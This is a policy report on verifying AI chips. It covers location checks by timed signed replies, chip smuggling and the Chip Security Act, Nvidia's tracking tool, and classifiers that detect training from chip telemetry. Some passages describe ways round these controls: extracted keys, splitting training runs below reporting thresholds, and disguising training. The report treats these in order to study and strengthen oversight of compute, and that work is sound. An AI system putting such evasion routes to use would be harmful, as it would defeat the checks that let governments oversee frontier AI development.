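# The limits of chip-level verification in AI governance: rented compute, hidden customers, pooled compute and published models

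## What can a chip be made to report?

Chip-level verification is any method by which an AI chip, its firmware or the software tied to it gives evidence about the chip's identity, location or use. Most of the interest in it comes from export control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and several other destinations, but this does little to stop a distributor in a third country from reselling the chips or a server company from shipping them on. Officials learn about such transfers from invoices and freight records, if at all. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for a chip that proves its location over a mobile network, reviews recent American smuggling cases and notes that investigators reconstructed the routes months or years later, with no help from the hardware.

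The most modest proposals would have a chip report only its location. More ambitious designs would have chips measure how much computation they perform, stop running when a license lapses, or block jobs that break an agreed rule. What a government could learn from any of these designs depends on the chips and on how developers use them.

### Why chips became the control point

A developer building a large AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send, but chips are physical objects that a seller can effectively withhold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual three reasons for governing compute. It is detectable, because big training runs draw a great deal of power at a physical site; excludable, because governments can restrict who buys the chips; and quantifiable, because arithmetic operations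 can be counted. An earlier survey, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), adds that the supply chain is concentrated, which may matter more in practice than the other three.

Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies TSMC's most advanced machines. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90 percent as of 2023. A government that can influence these few firms can therefore influence nearly every advanced AI chip before it leaves the factory. A rule for these chips need not affect many others, such as those in phones, cars and washing machines. High-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, according to a figure that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) quote in *Hardware-Enabled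 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

Frontier developers also need the chips in bulk. O'Gara and colleagues put the typical number at more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s per developer. A few smuggled chips aren't enough to train a frontier model, so a control can still work if it leaks a little. How much leakage it can tolerate depends partly on whether small groups of chips can work together at a distance. The argument also holds only for a limited time. Ansari warns that the period in which so few companies make these chips is ending, and that the more demanding hardware mechanisms would take years to develop and deploy.

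### What the chips do, and how to measure it

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. The chips run a batch of text through the model to get its predictions (the forward pass), then work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change to improve the predictions (the backward pass). They repeat this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on far less data, to give it a new skill or manner. Inference is the use of a finished model, which involves only forward passes and doesn't change the weights.

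The unit of all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the standard estimate that a forward and a backward pass together take 6*N* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters. That is the cost per token, so the total for a training run on *D* tokens is about

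training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so roughly two of the six operations per parameter belong to the forward pass and four to the backward pass. Inference takes about 2*N* operations per token. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) treats the two-to-one ratio as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to disguise training.

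By the formula, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just over the 10^25 threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and adds obligations for its developer. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an H100 sustains in practice, one chip would need about 950 years to complete the training, while ten thousand chips would need about five weeks.

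American export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which rates the chip, not the job it runs. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. An official can work it out from a purchase order, but calculating the FLOP in a training run takes information the order doesn't contain: how long the chips ran, how heavily they were used, and for what.

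### How a timed reply bounds a distance

Location is closer to routine use than anything else a chip might report about itself after it is sold. The leading method needs a clock and a chip that can prove its identity.

Modern AI chips already supply the proof of identity. Each holds a secret cryptographic key of its own and can use the key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that chip. A signed statement of this kind, about the chip's identity or the software it is running, is an attestation. The standard account of how to turn it into a location check is IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In outline:

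1. A "landmark" server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a challenge containing a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs a reply with its secret key and sends it back. The signature ties the reply to this chip, and the fresh number stops anyone from playing back an old recording.
3. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.
4. The verifier converts that time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

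The last step uses the speed of light in glass, which is about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. IAPS writes the maximum distance as *D* = 200 × *T*, with *D* in kilometers and *T* the one-way travel time in milliseconds. The server measures the round trip, so the verifier has to halve that time first. If a reply arrives 10 ms after the challenge, the signal has spent at most 5 ms traveling each way, and the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Each further millisecond on the round trip adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

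The reply time gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a quick reply from a chip registered in Malaysia, the chip is not in Shanghai. Officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", Erich Grunewald of IAPS says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The chip could still be anywhere within that limit.

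Short round-trip times are therefore more informative than long ones. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence, because an operator can always add delay but cannot make a signal arrive faster than its true travel time. A fast reply shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow one might come from a distant chip, a nearby chip behind a congested link, or an operator who is stalling. A round trip of 200 ms doesn't rule out any location on Earth, since no two places are much more than 20,000 km apart along the surface. Real connections can take longer than that, even over short distances. IAPS cites an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, which are less than 1,000 km apart, and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which are roughly nine times as far apart.

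A verifier worried about channels faster than fiber, such as radio or satellite links, can use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, in the formula. The 10 ms reply then places the chip within 1,500 km, a limit no technology can beat. This circle is larger, so a chip must reply faster to prove that it is within a given distance. Based on what it calls moderate experimentation with real landmark times, IAPS suspects that even chips quite close to a landmark would often reply too slowly to meet this stricter standard, perhaps more than half the time.

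### Why the answer is a region

One server places the chip within a disc on the map centered on that server. With several servers, the chip must be somewhere in the area where their discs overlap. That area can be small if the servers are close to the chip and all around it, but not small enough to identify an address.

The main reason is that internet traffic does not travel in straight lines. Routes depend on congestion, where the cables run and which networks have agreements with each other. IAPS traces a packet from Moscow to New York that could go through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. From the travel time, a landmark in New York could establish only that the chip was within 11,050 km, and router delays would loosen that bound further. Because detours and delays vary from minute to minute, the verifier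 has to set the time limit high enough that chips at their declared locations pass even when the network is slow. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that each extra millisecond allowed adds about 100 km of uncertainty.

Published figures for precision therefore range widely. IAPS gives roughly 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods. The experiments in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* located one rented chip to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, and another only to within 298 km where the nearest honest landmark was farther away. The difference came from the density of landmark servers, so a regulator could improve precision by buying more of them.

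Whether a region of that size is small enough depends on how close the chip is to a restricted country. A bound of 1,000 km will usually be enough for a chip in Brazil, because no restricted country is nearby. It is too loose around the Yellow Sea, where Qingdao is about 600 km from Seoul. A landmark in Seoul must receive the reply in under 6 ms to exclude Qingdao. Kaliningrad, which is Russian, is only about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so a landmark in Gdansk would need the reply in under 1 ms to exclude it. For this reason, IAPS separates the general problem of locating a chip anywhere in the world from the narrower problem of showing that it is outside a restricted country. IAPS considers the general problem unsolved against a capable adversary. The narrower one needs only a few landmarks per continent in most places, plus one for each major city near a sensitive border.

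Satellite positioning can locate a phone to within a few meters, but the receiver works out its own location and then reports it, so whoever controls the receiver can control the signals it receives and what it reports. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and one research team built a working spoofer for about $200. Data centers are also full of metal and radio noise, with no view of the sky. Methods that rely on nearby cell towers, Wi-Fi networks or internet addresses are accurate to within perhaps 50 to 500 meters in cities, and they are also easy to fool. Timing is less precise, but physics enforces the limit it sets on where a chip can be. The lower precision also benefits the chip's owner, because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) observes, such a coarse measurement reveals fairly little. The same paper suggests that a chip with the right security hardware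 could time the landmark itself and then attest only that it was in an allowed area, without disclosing even its rough position.

The check still depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone extracts the key, another machine can answer in the chip's place, and the timing will then reflect that machine's location. The check also works only while the chip has power and a network connection. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) accept that it would therefore miss a chip diverted between export and installation.

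None of this is expensive by the industry's standards. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald now allow just under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers, which is still small next to a chipmaker's profits. Estimates of the time needed have fallen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the method's feasibility as high but estimated that it would take two to four years, whereas Avellar and Grunewald count it among measures that are possible within about one year and point to a rudimentary prototype on the H100. Governments and companies have begun to act. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks for exported AI chips, and Nvidia will require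 many cloud companies outside the United States to run its monitoring tool, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

### More ambitious reports

A location check identifies a chip and where it is, but doesn't examine what the chip is computing. Other proposals would have the chip report some information about its computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a mechanism on the chip has the advantage of working directly from the code and data, while every other form of monitoring has to infer the computation from outside.

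The simplest addition is a meter, a set of circuits on the chip that would count the operations it performs. A regulator could compare the total with what the owner had declared. Ansari describes a design that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and each tracking an allowance that runs down with use. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1 percent of the area of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

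A meter that can also switch the chip off becomes a licensing system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which an authority grants each chip a limited number of FLOP or a fixed period of use. When that runs out, the chip shuts down or slows severely until the authority renews the license. The time between renewals could be very short. Rajaraman and colleagues propose "execution leases", which a chip earns each time it passes a location check. If the next check fails, computation halts when the lease expires and resumes after the chip passes again. So far they have tested the idea only in simulation.

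*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes the most general design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A flexHEG seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block whatever passes between the AI chip and the outside world. Because that processor is programmable, the parties to an agreement could decide on the rules later. They might cap the FLOP in a training run, require a current license for jobs above a certain size, or build safety tests into large training runs. New rules would arrive as firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and each would need signatures from an agreed number of parties. If anyone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. O'Gara and colleagues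 add encrypted links between chips, which could show which chips belong to one cluster and limit how many may join.

How well such meters and proofs could work is an open question, but they are certainly further away than location reporting. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and puts on-chip metering in the class that still "requires R&D", citing an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the security of the hardware itself as a severe and unsolved problem. For the next few years, then, a policy that relies on reports from chips will rely mostly on reports of their location.

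### Five questions about a chip

Imagine a data center outside Kuala Lumpur with a thousand licensed chips, every one of which replies to a landmark in the city within a millisecond. All of them are within 100 km, as their export papers promise. The replies would look exactly the same if the chips were serving a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI company that may not buy them, and the same again if they were forecasting the weather or training a model. Avellar and Grunewald split the problem into end-location, end-user and end-use. Because chips work in groups and finished models travel, a fuller list has five questions:

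1. **Where is the chip?** Location verification answers this question and none of the others.
2. **Who uses it?** The owner of a chip can rent it over a network to a customer on another continent, and the customer who signs the contract may be a front. "Account laundering" is a convenient name for hiding the real user behind resellers, shell companies or false accounts.
3. **For what?** Training, fine-tuning and inference can all run on the same hardware, as can a good deal of science that has nothing to do with AI.
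4. **Together with which other chips?** A cluster too small to worry anyone may be one part of a larger whole. "Compute pooling" will mean making separately owned or rented groups of chips work as one.
5. **Where does the resulting model go?** The weights are a file. Once the developer has them, they can leave the building without the chips, and if the developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model.

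"Compute structuring" is an established term in the research literature, unlike "account laundering" and "compute pooling", which are only descriptive labels. Seferis and Fist define it as splitting or modifying computing work to avoid regulation. The word comes from finance, where "structuring" means breaking a large transaction into small ones that fall below a bank's reporting threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) had already applied it to training runs spread over several data centers or cloud providers. Seferis and Fist use it more broadly, to cover a run cut into consecutive stages, a run divided among accounts that work in parallel, and a run disguised as some other kind of work. The term therefore concerns both what the chips are doing and which chips are working together. The training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from the earlier example could be split into two consecutive jobs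 of 6 × 10^24, and a cloud provider that looked only for single jobs above 10^25 would report neither.

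## How far can a location report be trusted, and which chips send none?

Location checks are mainly meant to catch smuggled chips, and smuggling usually begins with a legal sale. A distributor or shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips openly, relabels them and ships them to China. Then the shell company disappears. Erich Grunewald of IAPS described this route to Transformer in 2025 and said shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data center.

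A long supply chain helps hide the diversion. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers to sell to data centers and cloud companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer faced an indictment in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

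Some of the alleged methods are crude. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, mentions defendants who staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers might well miss this, but a signed location check would catch it because neither a dummy server nor a relabeled one can produce a signature from the missing chip's key.

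### How much gets through

The total smuggled into China is uncertain. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months, after a stop in Southeast Asian ports. The black market has no list price, but at an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 33,000 chips. By comparison, Nvidia's legal sales of less advanced chips to China brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026.

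Prosecutors' figures are closer to first-hand, but each covers a single scheme and remains an allegation until a court rules on it. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which summarizes a House committee release, says the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars. The Washington Examiner mentions another case from the same month, involving over 600 chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, closer to the price of an eight-chip server than of a single chip, so the 600 may be servers and the number of chips several times larger.

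These figures can't be added up to a total, because the cases may overlap with the Financial Times' $1 billion and leave out everything that nobody caught. If the charges are true, the trade has been worth billions of dollars, which means at least tens of thousands of chips.

Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion, but he has since told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly taken part, and said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer under American investigation. Press accounts of the hearing don't include an estimate from him of how many chips have been diverted.

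### What Nvidia's tool does

The one location tool in wide use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. It began in 2025 as opt-in software that let data center operators monitor their chips' power use, temperature and location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. By May 2026 it was free and generally available, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes it as a managed service for checking the health and integrity of large fleets. Honest operators therefore have reasons to use it that are unrelated to export control.

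On November 30, 2026, the day before Huang faced questions in the House, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are specialist companies that rent out AI computing power. Each operator runs the software to verify the identity and location of its own chips, and the Commerce Department can audit the results, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*. Nvidia presumably sees the data too, since this is a managed service. The company also says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to make sure chips stay where they should be, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports.

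Neither account mentions any penalty for an operator whose chips stop reporting. Nvidia can refuse to sell that customer more chips. Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia was obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments. But this is a weak deterrent for a shell company that planned to order only once.

How far a location report can be trusted also depends on how the tool works out the chip's location. If an outside server times a signed reply from the chip, the operator cannot make a distant chip look close. If the software instead relies on an internet address or on what the operator types in, the report is reliable only if the operator is honest. The press accounts of the announcement do not make clear which method the tool uses, and a regulator would need to know before relying on the results.

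Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data center processors. A single frontier developer can use more chips than that, so the tool covers only a small part of the world's stock. Operators enrolled those chips while the tool was optional, and operators who volunteer for tracking are probably not the ones who smuggle chips. The tool's record so far is therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch smugglers.

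### What the Chip Security Act would require

Nvidia can change its policy at any time. The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking, from other chip designers as well as Nvidia. As of December 4, 2026, it was not yet law. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland cites unnamed people who said House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the final version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The last approval came from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Congress had not published the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Passage seems likely, since the defense package has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland.

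The Act had taken a year and a half to get that far. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026, and by November the Senate's version of the defense bill included it and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. The administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

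Eastland's sources say that the bills changed little in the final negotiations. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, put forward in June 2026 as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* is therefore a reasonable guide to the contents, though the final wording may differ. It would give the Commerce Department 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on the available methods, 270 days to propose regulations, and a year to issue a final rule. From then on, any covered chip sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it to a destination of concern. These are countries under an American arms embargo, plus any that the Secretary of Commerce adds.

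Despite its name, the mechanism need not be on the chip. Huizenga's text lists several kinds that would qualify:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of them, or from another body the Secretary considers reliable;
- timed replies to a landmark server;
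- other methods that the Secretary finds convincing.

The department could ask for different methods in different regions or from different companies. The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Rep. Huizenga's office, was considerably stricter and would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. A draft from two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and allowed audits in place of timed replies.

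The practical argument for the flexibility is that an American cloud company that runs its own data center in Finland can account for its chips without a landmark server. But dummy servers and swapped labels can defeat a plain inventory. An audit would be much stronger if the auditor also had each chip sign a challenge on the spot. The June text would allow the department to require this but would not oblige it to.

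The duty to report problems also changed. The 2025 wording required an exporter to tell the department if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Under the June 2026 text, the final rule "may" require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. An exporter could therefore have to report a chip without credible information that anything was wrong. However, the department can now choose whether to impose the duty, and a chip that stays in Malaysia but passes to a different user would no longer trigger it.

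The 2025 draft also listed "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, among the subjects the department would study. The June 2026 text drops this item.

### The chips that send nothing

Neither scheme reaches every chip that matters. The table compares Nvidia's requirement, as announced, with the June 2026 text of the Act.

| Chips | Nvidia's neocloud requirement | Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) |
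|---|---|---|
| New Nvidia chips at a non-US neocloud | Covered | Covered |
| New Nvidia chips at a foreign distributor, manufacturer or university | Not covered | Covered |
| Nvidia chips already abroad | Unclear | Probably not, unless they move again |
| Data center AI chips from other American designers | Not covered | Covered if they fall under the same export classifications |
| Chips inside the United States | Not covered | Excluded |
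| Chips made in China | Not covered | Not covered in practice |
| Chips already smuggled | No report likely | No report likely |

Nvidia's requirement is poorly suited to stopping the usual kind of smuggling. The chips typically go missing at a distributor or shell company before anyone installs them. Those firms are not neoclouds, so a smuggler with a warehouse in Malaysia would never have to run the software. The requirement is more useful against a cloud company that buys 5,000 chips, keeps 4,000 and sells the rest, because the company must now account for all 5,000. The Act would close much of this gap by attaching the duty to the export, if the department chooses a check that works on chips still in their crates. A timed reply would not work on those chips, because a chip needs power and a connection to send one.

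Older chips are harder to deal with. Under the June text, the duty applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so a chip that reached its buyer in 2024 can probably stay with that buyer without any mechanism. The Secretary would have a separate power to verify the location and ownership of chips already exported, and could use it to ask about older ones. Those chips could respond to a landmark server only if their hardware and firmware allowed it. The public demonstration used an H100, which holds a suitable signing key. A chip without such a key has no secure way to identify itself, so its owner would have to rely on paperwork and visits.

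The exclusion for chips inside the United States leaves another opening. Someone who buys chips from an American reseller and takes them abroad without a license exports them illegally, but the law did not require those chips to have a mechanism while they were in the United States.

Chinese-made chips are outside the system because the United States does not export them. In 2025 Transformer cited reports that China was trying to triple its output of AI chips the following year, though Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, remained far behind in quality and scale. Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary may waive the requirements after 30 days' notice to Congress if so many foreign chips without mechanisms are on the market that the rule has become an undue burden on American companies, and if other export powers have not solved the problem.

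Chips that have already reached China will keep working. Their new owners have no reason to run Fleet Intelligence, and the Act would not direct the department to require a way to switch chips off. A location check can slow the growth of the smuggled stock and perhaps help investigators identify who supplied it, but the existing stock will shrink only as the chips wear out or become obsolete.

### A missing report is a reason to inspect

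If a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers its landmark every day for six months and then stops, it may be on a truck to Shenzhen, but it may also be broken, in storage or behind a newly reconfigured firewall. Large data centers always have some machines out of service, so honest customers will regularly miss reports in any large tracking scheme.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Say a scheme covers 100,000 chips, and smugglers have taken 100 of them, all of which have stopped reporting. Say also that on any given day 1 percent of the remaining chips are out of contact for innocent reasons. If *d* is the share of chips that smugglers have taken and *q* is the share of the others that are out of contact, the chance that a missing chip is a smuggled one is

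*d* / (*d* + *q*(1 − *d*)) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

About 1,100 chips send no location report, and only one in eleven of them has gone to China. An official who treated every missing report as proof of smuggling would usually be wrong.

Waiting makes it more likely that a chip still missing was smuggled. If 95 percent of the innocent chips are reporting again within a month, about 50 of them remain on the list with the 100 smuggled ones, so two-thirds of the list is smuggled chips. This is a good argument for the repair period in Huizenga's text. However, a shell company given a month may close its office before an inspector arrives. A sensible rule would probably set the period by risk, with several weeks for a large operator with a long record and a few days for a new company near a known smuggling route.

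The pattern of missing reports also matters. Twelve failures scattered across a large data center look like ordinary wear, but if 600 chips from a single order stop reporting in the same week, someone should visit the site. A late reply is also weak evidence that a chip has moved, but if a chip that used to answer in 2 ms now never answers in under 40 ms, someone should ask why.

All of this assumes that inspectors are available to visit. Transformer describes resources as extremely constrained at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. A list of missing chips could help the bureau choose where to send its few inspectors, which may well be the most valuable thing a location scheme offers. But following up the list takes work, and if nobody does it, smugglers will soon learn that they can ignore the list.

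### Security, trust and Beijing

The chip industry at first argued that tracking was not ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bill's "burdensome" requirements might cost too much and fail anyway, and asked for a technical review first. Other critics pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, but supporters replied that no redesign was necessary. James Petrie, a compute security researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows the necessary key already embedded in its processors. The demonstration on the H100 used ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks. Nvidia's announcement in November 2026 further weakens the feasibility objection, because Nvidia is requiring its customers to do the tracking.

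Security weaknesses are a more serious worry, and how serious depends on the method. A timed reply adds little risk because it exposes none of the customer's data or models. Fleet management software adds more because it runs continuously inside the data center and sends out information about every machine. An attacker who broke into the service could learn where a company's chips are and how hard they are working, and might find a way further in. Huizenga's text has the department study whether each proposed enhancement could introduce new vulnerabilities, and states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. These provisions favor the timed reply, though they don't remove the risk.

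If foreign governments come to see American chips as surveillance devices because of location checks, some may turn to Huawei. The controls would then have cost American companies sales without keeping computing power from China. So far this is a prediction, and the critics whom Transformer quotes offer no figures for lost sales. While Huawei's chips remain much worse, most buyers will probably accept a check that reveals only a rough location, but the objection will get stronger as the alternatives improve. Some buyers may even gain from the check, because under Huizenga's text the department would consider looser export rules for chips that carry a mechanism.

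Beijing objects that a chip that reports its location might also contain a backdoor. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's processors in 2025, and the company replied that they contain no backdoors or kill switches. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* (2025) reports that Nvidia repeated its denial about kill switches when it launched its tracking software that December. Nvidia is right on the narrow technical point, because a location check requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch.

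China still has some grounds for suspicion. The marked-up 2025 draft of the Act includes a study of ways to alter how illicitly acquired chips function, and American researchers have openly proposed chips that stop working when a license lapses or a location check fails. The June 2026 text drops that study and says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch. But this clause is only a rule for interpreting the Act and does not prohibit kill switches. The department would also still have to consider possible enhancements every year for several years.

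## Can hardware signals show what a chip is training?

Rules on AI development mostly concern what chips compute, which a location check cannot show. A regulator enforcing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs to know how much compute a training run used. It would also like to know what data the developer used, what the model is for, which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, and what safeguards the model has.

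*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides an overseer's job into checking that a developer's declarations are true and that they are complete. To check that a declaration is true, the overseer has to identify the model, data and code and then run tests on them. To check for omissions, it has to account for all the computing time in known data centers and look for undeclared chips. Hardware signals are far more helpful for finding omissions than for confirming declarations, because most of what a declaration contains leaves no physical trace.

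| What an overseer wants to know | Trace in the hardware |
|---|---|
| Size of the run | Strong: number of chips, hours, energy, operations |
| Whether the chips are training at all | Fairly strong: power pattern, memory use, traffic |
| Training data | Almost none: a page of chemistry and a page of poetry take the same arithmetic |
| Purpose | None |
| Safety tests | Little: testing a model is inference and looks like other inference |
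| Safeguards | Almost none: a refusal takes about as much work per word as an answer |

### What training looks like from outside

Nvidia's chips already continuously measure their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses nine of these measurements, sampled once a second: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server. Sampling them doesn't measurably slow the job. More detailed monitoring tools exist, but one that the paper cites adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time.

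To distinguish training from inference, a verifier needs to look at how power use changes over time. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes the total power needs of the two as comparable. Training takes more energy per token, but a verifier can't see how many tokens a chip is processing.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that power draw in large training runs rises and falls about once a second. The chips draw high power while they compute and less while they exchange results. Because all the chips peak together, training leaves a data center little spare power capacity. An earlier study cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) put that spare capacity at about 3 percent for training and 21 percent for inference. Inference servers keep adding and dropping users' requests, so their power draw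 usually has no regular cycle, but Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk inference jobs can produce a cycle like that of training.

After each backward pass, the chip applies the calculated changes to the weights, a step known as the optimizer update. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this step, which inference lacks, does the most to make training recognizable. During the update, the chip moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so its power draw dips briefly.

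Training also uses memory differently from inference. A chip used for training must store the weights, the changes it is calculating to them and the optimizer's running averages, while inference needs the weights and a working record of each conversation. When a training run spans many chips, they must also combine their changes throughout the run, which creates recognizable traffic on the links between them. Utilization is the weakest signal on its own, since other work, such as weather forecasting, can also keep a chip fully busy.

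### How workload classification works

To classify workloads, researchers first run a library of known jobs, record the signals from each and cut the recordings into short windows. For each window they calculate summary figures, such as average power, how regularly power rises and falls, and whether power and memory activity move together. They fit a statistical model to find which combinations of these figures go with training. The two most thorough recent experiments both use a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the figures and casts a vote. The votes give a probability that the chip is training, and the system's operator chooses the cutoff for raising an alarm.

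The telemetry study recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop part to the B200 data center chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time using 30-second windows of telemetry. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else as training. A regulator probably wouldn't need to rebuild it for each new Nvidia chip, because versions fitted to eight of the chip models made almost no mistakes on the ninth.

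At a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, a chip that did only inference would set off about 88 alarms a day, because a day contains 2,880 half-minute windows. The errors would probably cluster on the few jobs that most resemble training, so most customers would see no false alarms and an unlucky one would see hundreds. An overseer should therefore wait for a pattern that lasts for hours or days before acting. The delay matters little for frontier training, because the runs last for weeks.

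### What happens when the user hides the training

Earlier classifiers had reached about 95 percent accuracy on cooperative clusters, but when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested one against deliberate evasion. The telemetry study, published in June, did this in five rounds. In each round, the researchers invented new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier on the results. Across the five rounds, they tested 20 families of disguises.

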